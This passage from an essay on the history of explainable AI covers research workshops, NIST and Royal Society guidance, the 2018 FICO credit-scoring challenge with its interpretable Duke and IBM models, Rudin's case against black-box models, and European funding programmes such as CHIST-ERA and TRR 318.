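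Some of these findings describe what people like, which is not always what helps them. Miller and colleagues report that the probability of a cause being true is not what matters most to people in an explanation, and that people prefer simple explanations even to more likely ones. They suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust. But a designer who follows this advice too closely could produce the plausible but misleading explanations that Lipton warned about. If the goal is appropriate trust, the preference for simplicity is partly a weakness to guard against.

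*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) is a good example of what Miller and his co-authors had asked for. The researchers took principles from philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences, built an explanation method on them, and tested it in a user study. The method uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. In its simplest form, it compares how likely a piece of evidence e would be under a hypothesis h and under an alternative h′:

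log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

If 48-month loans are four times as common among past borrowers who defaulted as among those who repaid, a 48-month term contributes log 4 in favour of default. If they are equally common in both groups, it contributes log 1, which is zero. The measure is contrastive because it always compares one possibility with another.

This paper would probably have received full marks on both 2017 scores. It also recommended that anyone who proposes a method say which notion of interpretability they mean. Lipton had asked for the same thing at the first ICML workshop five years earlier, but it had evidently not become standard practice.

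### The IJCAI workshop after 2017

In an invited talk for a 2018 workshop, summarised in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), Miller promised to show that most work in explainable AI was "ignorant of the social sciences". By 2019 he was one of the IJCAI workshop's four organisers, along with Rosina Weber of Drexel University, Daniele Magazzeni of King's College London, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, which was evaluating the DARPA programme's teams.

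In the call for papers, *CFP* (Miller, 2019), the organisers invited people from human-computer interaction, human factors, philosophy, and cognitive and social psychology as well as AI. They complained that AI researchers measured success by accuracy rather than by what users understood. They suggested alternatives such as user satisfaction, mental models and how well people and systems perform together, which were close to the measures in the DARPA programme.

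The workshop took place in Macau in August 2019. Miller, Weber and Magazzeni (2020), in *Report on the 2019 International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence*, put attendance at more than 160 registered participants, making it the largest workshop at the conference. It included an invited talk and 23 others, and the day ended with a discussion of the state of the field.

The next edition was due in 2020 but took place online in January 2021. Three of its four invited speakers came from universities with teams in the DARPA programme. One of them, Shane Mueller, a psychologist at Michigan Technological University, spoke about how physicians explain a changed diagnosis. The fourth speaker, Simone Stumpf, spoke about how the fields of AI and human-computer interaction could work together. DARPA had required its teams to mix disciplines, and some of the people it funded seem to have continued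 to do so at this meeting, which DARPA did not run.

Most of the 18 contributed papers still came from computer scientists, but the sessions covered planning and search as well as machine learning. In the 2019 call, the organisers had insisted that people need explanations however a system got its model, even if a person wrote it by hand. A robot that plans a route from a map drawn by engineers can puzzle its operator as much as a neural network can. The workshop may have done more to connect branches of AI with one another than to connect AI with the social sciences.

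The IJCAI Workshop on XAI also drew later organisers from its own contributors, which shows that the subject no longer depends on a few enthusiasts. The workshop lists six organisers for its 2025 edition. Five of them had papers at the January 2021 meeting, and none was among the four organisers from 2019.

### How invitations spread the stated needs

Organisers had to explain why a meeting was worth attending, and their invitations spread claims about why explainable AI was needed from one group of researchers to another. In November 2019, the International Conference on Computer Vision in Seoul included a workshop on models that process images. The invitation, KAIST's *2019 ICCV Workshop on Interpreting and Explaining Visual Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), stated that the GDPR "mandates a right to explanation". This was still disputed, but an image-recognition researcher who read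 only the invitation would have had no reason to suspect that.

Project funding also led to meetings. The organisers of NL4XAI, a European project on explanations in ordinary language, planned a series of workshops and scheduled the first alongside a conference on text generation. This gave linguists and computer scientists who already worked on text a reason to take up explanation.

### Meetings designed to mix disciplines

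Researchers from other disciplines were welcome at most of these workshops but had to adapt to the customs of computer science, including short papers in a prescribed format. Some organisers instead tried to design a meeting around the mix of disciplines. The organisers of CEx, a workshop on comprehensibility and explanation in AI, observed that interpretability research nearly always stopped long before it reached realistic situations with users. They scheduled philosophical work on what an explanation is, psychological work on measuring whether people understand a system, and practical work on design.

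The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, invited developers, designers, policymakers and legal experts to a one-day workshop and put them into mixed groups of five or six, each guided by a member of staff. The groups spent the first half of the day trying to agree on what explainability should mean across their disciplines, and the second half working on particular uses. Umang Bhatt, McKane Andrus, Adrian Weller and Alice Xiang wrote about the discussions in "Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders", which appeared on the IJCAI programme in January 2021. Bhatt, Weller and Xiang were also among the organisers of the 2020 ICML workshop, so they could tell machine-learning researchers directly what the lawyers and policymakers had said.

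Specialists in human-computer interaction had their own large conference, CHI. *Emerging Perspectives in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2019), the outline of a workshop at CHI in Glasgow, is mainly about making machine learning accessible to people without specialist skills rather than about explanation. A series on human-centred explainable AI began at CHI in 2021. Its first organisers included Sandra Wachter, who had disputed the right to explanation and then helped to invent counterfactual explanations, and the psychologist Martina Mara. They wanted researchers to study the people and organisations around an AI system as well as the model.

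Policy bodies also held discussions and wrote documents for officials. The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, published a briefing on explainable AI in November 2019. The Society told policymakers that different users need different kinds of explanation, and that explanations alone cannot settle who is accountable for a decision.

In the United States, NIST published a draft of four principles for explainable AI in 2020, held a public workshop in January 2021, and issued the final version that September. Under these principles, a system should give reasons for its output, the reasons should be meaningful to the people who receive them, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The second and third principles deal with the problem in Miller's findings, because an explanation can be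 easy to understand and still be wrong. NIST also compared AI systems with people and noted that people's explanations of their own judgments are often unreliable. But the principles are general and do not specify how accurate or meaningful a bank's explanation has to be.

### A conference of its own

The first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence was held in Lisbon in July 2023, and later ones were held in Malta and Istanbul. Before then, people who worked on explanation had mostly met at workshops within larger conferences.

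Researchers outside computer science have something to gain from a separate conference such as the World Conference, which publishes its papers as books. The organisers of the 2018 ICML workshop and the 2020 IJCAI workshop told authors that they would not publish the papers in formal proceedings. That suits a computer scientist who plans to submit a longer version to a major conference later, but it is much less useful to a psychologist or a lawyer, who may have no such plan and would be travelling to a machine-learning conference to give a short talk that hardly counts towards a career.

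The drawback of a separate conference is that it attracts mainly people who already think explanation matters. At IJCAI or NIPS, engineers with no particular interest in the subject could drop in from other sessions. LeCun would probably not have travelled to a conference on explainable AI to argue that nobody needs it, and the debate in Long Beach would have been much less lively without him. The field may also divide further, since researchers in mechanistic interpretability have set up their own workshops.

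So far the separate conference has added to the older meetings without replacing them, as the 2025 IJCAI workshop shows. While both continue, the field seems in little danger of isolation, and researchers from other disciplines have one more place where their work counts. However, attendance is weak evidence that the disciplines have met. It would be better to check whether researchers use what is known about human explanation and also test the result on people.

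## The FICO credit-scoring challenge of 2018

FICO announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge on 7 December 2017. DARPA had cited no survey or case to show that analysts and drone operators needed explanations, but FICO could point to lenders with a legal duty to give them. According to the online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application, cuts a credit line or worsens its terms to send the customer specific reasons in writing within thirty days. Lenders call this letter an adverse-action notice.

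FICO's older models produced a reason with every score, such as too little time since the applicant last opened a credit line, which made the notices easy to write. Machine learning models did not produce these reasons. FICO wrote in a blog post, quoted in Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, that without explanations these models "cannot meet regulatory requirements" and that financial institutions therefore could not adopt them.

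FICO also had a commercial interest in explainability. In April 2018 it released a product called Explainable AI, which runs a customer's model on many different inputs and shows how the output changes, as BigDATAwire (2018) reported. The same month, FICO (2018) promoted the challenge in a press release that described the company as a pioneer of explainable AI for more than 25 years. The legal duty was real, but the prize also drew attention to a problem that FICO was selling a product to solve.

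### The data, the judging and the winners

Quartz named the partners as Google, Oxford, Imperial College London, MIT, UC Berkeley and UC Irvine. FICO's April press release lists the same universities and the US Department of Defense, but not Google.

FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications from US homeowners for home-equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their home. The applicants had asked for between $5,000 and $150,000. Each application came with 23 facts from the applicant's credit records, such as the average age of their accounts. Entrants had to predict whether the applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain both the model as a whole and its individual predictions. For 18 of the 23 inputs, FICO also specified the direction of the effect, so a model could not, for example, treat someone as a higher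 risk because more time had passed since their last late payment.

FICO gave first place to the entry whose explanations scored best in a test. The test measured how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the subject but did not have the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. Nobody tested the explanations on applicants, although FICO had justified the challenge partly by what customers expected.

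A team from IBM Research won the challenge, and a New York University team came second. The NYU team included two undergraduates, Gomez and Holter, who heard about the challenge just after arriving for a summer research programme. A grant competition would hardly have reached these students. According to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, most of their competitors were professional groups, industry laboratories and doctoral students. A third team, led from Duke University, received a separate FICO Recognition Award.

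The Duke entry became the best known, partly because of how the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a member of the team, told the story. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a contest to build a complicated black box and explain it, in which one team "did not follow the rules" and submitted an interpretable model instead. The team's paper from the time, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), gives a less dramatic account. It says the guidelines did not necessarily ask for a fully interpretable model, which does not mean they forbade one. IBM's winning entry was also interpretable, since it consisted of a few rules. But most entrants built opaque models and explained them afterwards, according to the Duke team's longer paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability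 in Financial Lending*.

### One applicant in the Duke model

The Duke team sorted the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has a small model, called a subscale, which gives points for each input and converts the total into a probability of default. One input is an "external risk estimate", where higher is better. An applicant with an estimate below 64 gets 1.799 points towards default, and one with 81 or more gets −1.094. The points change in steps at fixed thresholds, and the training procedure restricts each step to the direction FICO specified.

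A second layer combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the subscale probabilities, the α's are non-negative weights, b is a fixed starting value, and σ turns the total into the final probability r.

The team's website included an example applicant, "Demo 1", with an estimated 95.2% risk of default. The late-payment subscale contributed most to the total score, with 1.973 points, followed by the length of credit history with 1.947. Because the formula is public, anyone can calculate the effect of each. A risk of 95.2% corresponds to a total of about 2.99. Without the points for late payments, the total would be 1.01, which is still a 73% risk. Without the points for credit history either, the risk would be about 28%. A letter that mentioned only late payments would therefore mislead Demo 1, who would still be a poor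 risk without any late payments.

Chen and colleagues also list the four most important reasons for the prediction. The first is a code of 6 or less for the worst late payment in the past year, on a scale where lower codes mean more risk. The second is that no more than 95% of the applicant's accounts had always been paid on time. The third is that the accounts were on average no more than 48 months old, and the fourth is that they were on average no more than 69 months old. Anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth, so the four reasons give the applicant only three facts. The list matches the calculation, but somebody would still have to rewrite it for a customer.

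On the website, a user could enter all 23 values, see the subscales coloured by risk, and click on any subscale to see the arithmetic. The site also gave short summaries of the model's behaviour, including one which said that the model had predicted high risk for all 700 people in the data with a low external risk estimate and credit-card-type balances above about 73% of their limit. Another display showed the five most similar past borrowers. In the example the team printed, the model had predicted that all five would default, but one had kept up with payments. A loan officer could not learn this from the score of 95.2% alone.

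The Duke model still has one opaque input, the external risk estimate. FICO's data description defines it only as a "consolidated version of risk markers", so it is itself a kind of score that somebody else calculated. A user can see exactly how the model uses the number but not where it came from. The same is true of rules produced with IBM's method. In a tutorial for AI Explainability 360, the IBM toolkit that Arya and colleagues built, a simplified version of the method produced two rules from the FICO data. They classify an applicant as a bad risk if the external risk estimate is 75 or less and the applicant has no more than 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the estimate is 72 or less and the applicant has more than 17. These rules were right 69.7% of the time.

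### How accurate the interpretable models were

The Duke team compared its model with many others by training each on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The table gives the average results for models that used the team's version of the inputs, in which values were divided at thresholds. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

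| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | Interpretable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Duke's single-layer version | Interpretable | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost (many combined decision trees) | Opaque | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | Opaque | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, eight layers | Opaque | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest (many averaged decision trees) | Opaque | 69.7% | 0.757 |
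| IBM's rules | Interpretable | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The Duke model's lead over XGBoost is too small to matter, since accuracy typically varied by about two percentage points from one test to the next. The important result is that the Duke model was no less accurate. The team's data preparation also helped the competing models, as XGBoost reached only 70.9% accuracy with the original inputs.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* criticises IBM's rules for ignoring most of an applicant's credit history and for giving a yes or no instead of the degree of risk a lender wants. The second criticism is fair, but the AUC of 0.621 given for the rules looks too low. For a model that outputs only yes or no, AUC is the average of its accuracy on defaulters and its accuracy on everyone else. About half the people in the data defaulted, so a model that is right 71% of the time should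 have an AUC close to 0.71. That would still be well below the Duke model's.

The Duke team ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but others found much the same. In the AI Explainability 360 tutorial, a weighted combination of simple rules reached 72.6% and did better than the tutorial's neural network. FICO scientists who tried to improve on the company's own US score with machine learning also concluded that a credit model can predict very well without being opaque.

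IBM's researchers had already tested their rules on other data. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) compared them with an opaque benchmark, a random forest, on 15 public data sets. The forest was more accurate on ten, by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the rules were more accurate on five, once by more than nine points. Even small differences can matter. On a set of breast tumour measurements, the rules made about twice as many errors as the forest (6.0% against 2.8%). A more flexible interpretable model, such as Duke's, might have closed that gap.

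### The DARPA chart and Rudin's argument

These results conflict with a chart that had helped to define the field. The chart, from Gunning's slides for DARPA's 2016 briefing, plots prediction accuracy against explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees are at the opposite end, and other methods are in between. The chart illustrates an assumption and reports no measurements. It has no scale and refers to no data set, and its explainability axis is labelled "notional". The programme's managers later wrote that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, which also fits badly with the chart.

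In the 2021 slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calls the chart "phony baloney" and asks which data and which measure of accuracy it assumes. Rudin had already made the full case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in a journal the following year. That paper calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data whose inputs are already meaningful. On such data, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once someone has prepared the inputs properly.

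Rudin's second argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", as she writes in a passage quoted in a 2019 blog summary of the paper, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. This objection is strong against methods like LIME, which replace the opaque model with a simpler one, but weaker against counterfactual explanations. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, that can be exactly true of the model, even though it leaves out nearly everything else.

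People also need to check the calculation. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US criminal justice. Staff enter 137 answers by hand for each person. If 1% of answers are wrong, a form has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. The prisoner Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. Someone with a copy of the form could have found a wrong answer, but would have needed the formula to show that it had changed the score.

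IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* quotes Rudin's proposal to allow an opaque model for a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model is equally accurate. The proposal does not specify who must look for the interpretable model or how hard. The Duke team had to use its knowledge of credit to group the inputs, and a lender that made little effort could easily report that it had found nothing.

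### Replies to Rudin

The most important limit on the FICO result is the kind of data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every input in the credit data was already meaningful, so the model did not have to discover useful features itself. They write that most methods tend to perform about equally well in such cases. In an X-ray, by contrast, a single pixel means nothing, and a model has to learn to recognise shapes before it can classify anything. Rudin argues that interpretable models can match opaque ones in image recognition too, and cites a neural network for breast scans that compares parts of a new image with typical earlier cases. That example is promising but covers only one area, and the slides contain none for language.

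Even for tabular data, the FICO result shows only that the trade-off is not universal. Nearly every method peaked at about 73%, which suggests that credit records contain limited information about who will default. A data set with more complicated patterns would be a harder test. The comparison is also from 2021, and a new one would have to include opaque methods developed since.

Skeptric's blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* questions whether interpretable models can almost always match the accuracy of black-box models, because interpretable ones rarely appear in open machine learning competitions. That is some evidence, but those competitions often reward tiny gains in accuracy that a bank might willingly give up. The post is also mistaken that interpretable models didn't win even the interpretability contest, since IBM won it with a set of interpretable rules.

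Commercial interests may be a bigger obstacle to using interpretable models than accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspected that FICO might prefer a "secret sauce" to a model anyone could read, and were unsure whether they had served FICO's needs as much as its customers'. A lender that has already paid for an opaque model, and perhaps for software to explain it, has another reason to keep them. The law does little to change this, because an adverse-action notice has to give the reasons for only one decision, and a company can do that without publishing its model.

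Companies can also argue that applicants would exploit a public formula. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* replies that in a well-designed system, anything people do to improve their score should also make them less likely to default. But one input in the FICO data is the applicant's balance divided by their credit limit. As in Lipton's example, a borrower can lower this ratio just by getting a higher limit.

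## Civilian public funding in Europe, the United States and Asia

DARPA wanted explanations for military users, and FICO wanted them for credit scores. Civilian research agencies had no system of their own to explain, so they left more of the problem to researchers. One example is CHIST-ERA, a network of national agencies that fund computing research. It runs a joint call each year on two new topics, and explainable AI was one of the two for 2019. The 28 agencies that took part came from 25 countries, counting Québec as one. Most were European, but Israel and Turkey also contributed money.

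### How future applicants helped to define the problem

In a July 2019 talk in Budapest, *AI in CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, Mathieu Girerd of the French research agency ANR explained how CHIST-ERA chooses its topics (Girerd, 2019). The agencies and their scientific advisers pick two topics, then hold a conference open to any interested researcher. The conference advertises the call and helps set its scope, and applicants use it to find partners.

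The conference on the 2019 topics took place in Tallinn that June, so many of the people who helped define the problem were probably about to compete for the money to solve it. They would have known which questions a team could answer in three years, but less about what a patient or a loan applicant needed to know.

The description of the topic changed considerably during the year. In the draft version on Girerd's slides, neural networks work well but are "black boxes", many users need detailed information about a prediction, and making the models explainable would reduce their vulnerability and add transparency. By December, CHIST-ERA's *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019) began instead with trust and the social acceptance of AI. The agencies wanted developers to plan for explanation from the start, when they collect data and train a model, and noted that people with different technical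 knowledge need different explanations. CHIST-ERA credits the Tallinn meeting with forming the scope of the call, so researchers themselves seem to have moved the stated need from engineering towards social concerns.

The CHIST-ERA agencies wrote that a "right to an explanation" was likely in the future, although the GDPR had been in force for a year and a half. A month earlier, the organisers of the computer vision workshop in Seoul had told researchers that the GDPR already mandated such a right, which was a much riskier claim at the time.

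The agencies asked teams to measure how well explanations worked, for example by how much they increased transparency, trust and usability. Unlike DARPA, the agencies did not specify that the trust should be appropriate.

### Rules about countries and disciplines

Each team needed at least three independent partners seeking funding from three different countries. Two of those countries had to be EU members or associated with the EU's research programme, not counting the UK. Partners from one country could request no more than 60% of a project's funding, and a single partner no more than 40%. Projects lasted 24 or 36 months.

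An administrator could check all of this by counting, but the requirement to mix disciplines was less strict. CHIST-ERA describes its research as multidisciplinary and listed "enhanced interdisciplinarity" among the impacts it expected, and reviewers considered it as one part of a project's scientific quality. But a team made up only of computer scientists from Paris, Vienna and Lisbon was still eligible. DARPA, by contrast, had wanted a lead from human-computer interaction on every development team. CHIST-ERA also encouraged applicants to plan projects with end users and policymakers but did not require it.

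The two topics shared an indicative budget of about €16 million, with no fixed split between them. The Swedish and British agencies, and one agency each in Austria and Italy, would fund only explainable AI. Each agency paid only its own country's partners. France set aside €2 million and expected to support eight to ten projects, while Estonia set aside €100,000 and expected to support one.

This arrangement lets small countries take part without sending money abroad, but it can also leave money unspent. A highly ranked project may go unfunded because one partner's agency has run out of money, even if the others still have plenty. In Girerd's figures for the calls from 2010 to 2018, the agencies never made less than €7 million available, yet in one year they used only €4.1 million. This suggests that the risk is real, although a shortage of good proposals could have had the same effect. The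 EU reduced the risk in 2019 by adding its own money. The Czech agency TACR puts the EU's planned contribution to that phase of CHIST-ERA at €6 million, out of an estimated €20.2 million.

### 162 proposals and about a dozen explainable AI projects

Applicants sent in 162 short proposals for the two topics, and 79 teams went on to submit full ones, according to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, an entry in a database of joint European calls. Poland's National Science Centre (2020) announced that 17 projects had won funding, while ERA-LEARN lists 18. Either way, about 10% of the short proposals succeeded, compared with an average of 18% in CHIST-ERA's earlier calls.

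At least eleven of the projects funded under the CHIST-ERA 2019 call were in explainable AI. Eight appear in ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (2021), which lists the projects with French partners. The other three are SAI, on "social" explainable AI, MUCCA, on explanation in the sciences, and COHERENT, on robots that explain their decisions. EXPECTATION, whose *Project Abstract* describes work on personalised explanations, was probably a twelfth. Explainable AI therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the funded projects.

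Explainable AI's share of the money is harder to find. In *CHIST-ERA*, Portugal's funding agency, FCT, gives total budgets for four of the explainable AI projects, which average about €850,000. If the others cost about the same, the topic received between €9 million and €10 million. The four are not a random sample, since all had Portuguese partners, but Girerd gives a similar figure of €0.8 million to €1 million for a typical CHIST-ERA project.

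| Project | Subject | Total budget | Paid by Portugal | Portugal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIDOTE | Medical diagnosis | €957,478 | €87,021 | 9% |
| CIMPLE | Manipulated information | €1,080,590 | €90,000 | 8% |
| XAIface | Face recognition | €761,410 | €89,753 | 12% |
| XPM | Predictive maintenance of machines | €604,236 | €89,885 | 15% |

In the call, the Portuguese agency expected to support three projects with €300,000, but it eventually supported six across the two topics with €535,265. The UK had also expected to support three projects, and at least six of the eleven in explainable AI had a British partner. National limits were evidently more flexible than applicants could have known when choosing partners.

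The subjects had little in common and included, besides those in the table, medical images, privacy, robots and systems that learn by trial and error. None of the eleven titles mentions credit, hiring or welfare benefits, although a right to an explanation would matter most for decisions about these. The agencies had mentioned that right in the opening lines of the topic, but they let applicants choose the application, and most chose other ones.

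A panel of experts ranked the proposals, with help from outside reviewers on the full proposals. ANR's *Comité d'évaluation scientifique* (2020) names 22 members for the explainable AI topic. The chair came from the University of Washington, and three members worked in industry, at Apple, Orange and O2 Czech Republic. The rest came from universities and research institutes. Nobody came from a hospital, a regulator or a consumer group. Such a panel can judge whether a method is new and a plan is sound, but it has to rely heavily on applicants' own claims that doctors or citizens need what they propose to build.

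The agencies made the final choice from the panel's ranking. If proposals tied, they could apply criteria that were sensible for a network of national agencies but unrelated to explanation. They could favour projects from countries with money left over, try to give every agency at least one project, and give priority to a group of mostly eastern and central European countries that they wanted to bring in.

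### One budget from five countries

ANTIDOTE was a project on explaining diagnoses to medical trainees. It had partners in France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Portugal and ran for 40 months from April 2021, according to Université Côte d'Azur's *Antidote*. Of the project's €957,478 in funding, France's agency paid €358,851 to the university, which coordinated the project, and Portugal's paid €87,021 to Nova University Lisbon. The remaining €511,606 was for the other three partners. Spain's agency drew on the EU's NextGenerationEU recovery fund for its share.

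Over 40 months, the Portuguese money comes to less than €2,200 a month, barely enough to pay one junior researcher. The average across all five partners is about €57,000 a year each. DARPA had expected to spend at least $800,000 a year on each of its development teams, so the smallest team would have spent roughly ANTIDOTE's whole budget in less than a year and a half.

The partners also answered to five agencies, each with its own grant agreement. The project's dates differ too. Cabrio's summary on the French agency's website, *ArgumeNtaTIon-Driven explainable artificial intelligence fOr digiTal mEdicine*, gives a start date of March 2021 and a duration of 36 months. With so little money for each partner and so much to coordinate, a team like this would have found it difficult to run a large user study in a hospital.

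### What ANTIDOTE delivered

The team planned for a trainee to discuss a case with the system. Suppose a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, and the system suggests meningitis. The trainee could ask why, and the system would give arguments for meningitis and against the other likely diagnoses, which would make the explanation contrastive in Miller's sense. Like MYCIN's designers, the team thought that an explanation should be a conversation.

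To train such a system, the researchers needed examples of doctors arguing about diagnoses. *HiTZ@Antidote* (Agerri, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 622 questions from the exam that doctors take in Spain before specialist training. Volunteer doctors had written commentaries explaining the right answer and why the others were wrong. The team cleaned the collection, translated it into English and made it public. In *CasiMedicos-Arg*, Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues later added labels for the structure of the arguments.

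By 2024 the project had produced a set of software tools on a budget of less than €1 million. *ANTIDOTE* (2024) describes tools that analyse medical arguments in several languages and generate explanations of diagnoses, as well as medical language models and a multilingual test of medical question-answering.

But the doctors' commentaries explain medicine rather than a neural network, so a model trained on them can learn to write a convincing case for meningitis without revealing why it chose that diagnosis. Cabrio acknowledges in her summary that researchers had not properly studied how a network's internal states relate to the justification of its output, and the team hoped to combine the two. Where the team did not succeed, the model's explanations could be plausible but false, as Lipton had warned.

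This may not matter much for a trainee, because a sound medical argument is useful whoever or whatever produced it. Sviridova and colleagues point out that trainee doctors have to justify their own diagnoses and would benefit from tools for practising. That need is a good reason for the research, but it differs from the call's aim of making AI itself explainable.

Agerri and colleagues planned two kinds of evaluation. The first would measure how much the generated arguments overlapped with the doctors' text. In the second, medical students would judge whether the arguments were acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and whether they answered a person's doubts. Only the second could show whether anyone found the arguments helpful, but the students' opinions could not show that the system improved diagnosis. To test that, the team would have had to give trainees new cases and count their mistakes.

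### MUCCA and GraphNEx

The MUCCA project brought together researchers from Italy, Bulgaria, Romania and the UK who worked on particle physics, neuroscience, medical imaging and the flow of mucus. According to its website, the project ran from February 2021 to July 2025. Its partners thought that explanation methods often worked only in the field they had been adapted for, so they planned to try the same methods on very different scientific problems. DARPA had given up a similar idea of testing different methods on the same problems.

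In one case, a detector at the CERN laboratory had to estimate the path of a particle called a muon in less than 400 billionths of a second. The team got the time down to 84 billionths by training a small neural network to imitate a large one. They also tried to explain such networks, using saliency maps, simplified decision trees and a method that finds the most influential training examples. The saliency maps alone gave them too many explanations, some of which could contradict one another.

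In *Advancing Explainable AI*, a set of slides on MUCCA's results, Scardapane concludes that the many incompatible explanation techniques don't give scientists information they can easily take in, and that even an AI expert finds them hard to combine. He suggests that researchers will probably need neural networks that are explainable by design. This agrees with Rudin, and it is more telling because MUCCA had set out to use existing explanation methods. However, Scardapane presents it as a lesson from experience, and the slides contain no measured comparison of how well scientists worked with each method.

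MUCCA also shows how loosely applicants could interpret "multidisciplinary". It crossed more fields than most projects, but its partners all worked in the natural sciences, medicine or engineering. That was reasonable, since the scientists who needed the explanations were on the team. A project on decisions about citizens would have needed other expertise.

GraphNEx had partners in the UK, France and Switzerland. ANR's *Graph Neural Networks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's plan to split large neural networks into many small units, each with a precise task, and connect them to a store of knowledge that a person could read. The team chose to apply this approach to genetics and privacy.

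By the time its grant ended in July 2024, the GraphNEx team had produced methods, test data and several interfaces. *Interfaces for Privacy Advisor and User Feedback* presents the interfaces, including one that shows people the words a company's software might attach to a photograph they upload. Unlike most explainable AI projects, GraphNEx reached the general public directly. More than 100 visitors tried this interface at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London in September 2022, and the team reports that many of them liked it.

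A later version, the Privacy Advisor, displays the words as a cloud, grouped by type. The team showed it to 19 people at a computer vision conference in 2024, all but four of whom knew something about machine learning. Judging by the reported percentages, 15 of them answered the main question. Five felt they understood better what an image could reveal, eight were unsure, and two saw no benefit. The group was small and unrepresentative.

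The interface also does less than the plan proposed, because it shows people what software can infer from a photograph, such as religion or a romantic relationship, but not how the software infers it. Somebody deciding whether to post a holiday picture probably cares more about what it reveals. Like ANTIDOTE, GraphNEx seems to have found its most practical use in a task closely related to explaining AI, rather than in explaining AI itself.

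### A longer grant in Germany

The German Research Foundation (DFG) has probably put more money into a single centre, TRR 318, than CHIST-ERA's agencies put into their whole explainable AI topic. The centre belongs to the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld and studies "constructing explainability". It began in July 2021 with about €14 million, according to Paderborn University's *Collaborative Research Centre/Transregio (TRR) 318 "Constructing Explainability"*. In November 2025 the DFG approved roughly another €14 million for the three and a half years from January 2026.

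The stated reason for the DFG's *TRR 318* research centre is that citizens find it difficult to understand algorithms and accept the decisions they suggest. The centre's researchers argue that explainable AI has handled this badly by treating an explanation as something a machine delivers to a person. They think people build explanations together. For example, a loan officer who mentions a debt ratio will usually simplify the explanation if the borrower looks puzzled, but not if the borrower nods. The researchers want AI systems to notice and respond to such signals.

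This idea needs linguists and psychologists as much as computer scientists, and the centre now covers seven disciplines. Philipp Cimiano, one of the centre's leaders, said in an interview in Paderborn University's *Artificial intelligence* that bringing them together was the biggest challenge of the first four years. Each discipline had its own way of thinking, so they first had to develop a common language. A three-year project with partners in several countries would have had much less time to do that.

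The researchers recorded people explaining things to each other and found that explanations often start as a monologue but soon turn into a dialogue. They also built a system called SNAPE that adapts its explanation to a person's reactions. Paderborn University went further when it announced the new grant in *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*, stating that the research had demonstrated that explanations work only if they take the listener's perspective into account. The recordings are good evidence of how people talk, but they do not show that a machine that imitates this helps people make better decisions. Testing that would require comparing SNAPE with an ordinary written explanation.

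One of the centre's 20 or so projects is on "healthy distrust in explanations". It is a useful correction to the idea that explanations should make people accept AI, an idea the DFG comes close to endorsing in its own summary. A system that tracks a person's facial expressions and adjusts its wording until they stop frowning could be very good at persuading them of something false.

ChatGPT appeared when work at the centre was well under way. The centre's leaders quickly set up a group on language models and developed new projects from it. They did not need to ask a programme manager to rewrite a contract to do this.

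### Grants from the EU

The EU has also paid for explainable AI through its own research programmes. One of the largest efforts, XAI, had an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, a type of grant for established researchers who propose their own projects. In CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* states the need as "calibrated trust", which is close to what DARPA meant by appropriate trust. CORDIS also contains the team's report for the period up to September 2025.

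The team's best-known method, LORE, works much like LIME but fits a small decision tree to the opaque model's outputs. If a loan is refused, one branch of the tree gives the reason, such as that the applicant has no savings and wants more than 36 months to repay. A nearby branch gives a counterfactual, showing what would have led to approval.

The researchers tested explanations with more than 200 health professionals by showing them advice from a system and examining how far they trusted it. Unlike most of the online participants in the DARPA programme's studies, these professionals had relevant expertise.

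The report also lists about 150 publications, 26 workshops and 14 doctoral theses. The team says it helped establish requirements for explainable AI under the EU's AI Act. If so, the research and the law influenced each other, and researchers who cite the law as a reason for their work may belong to the community that helped interpret it.

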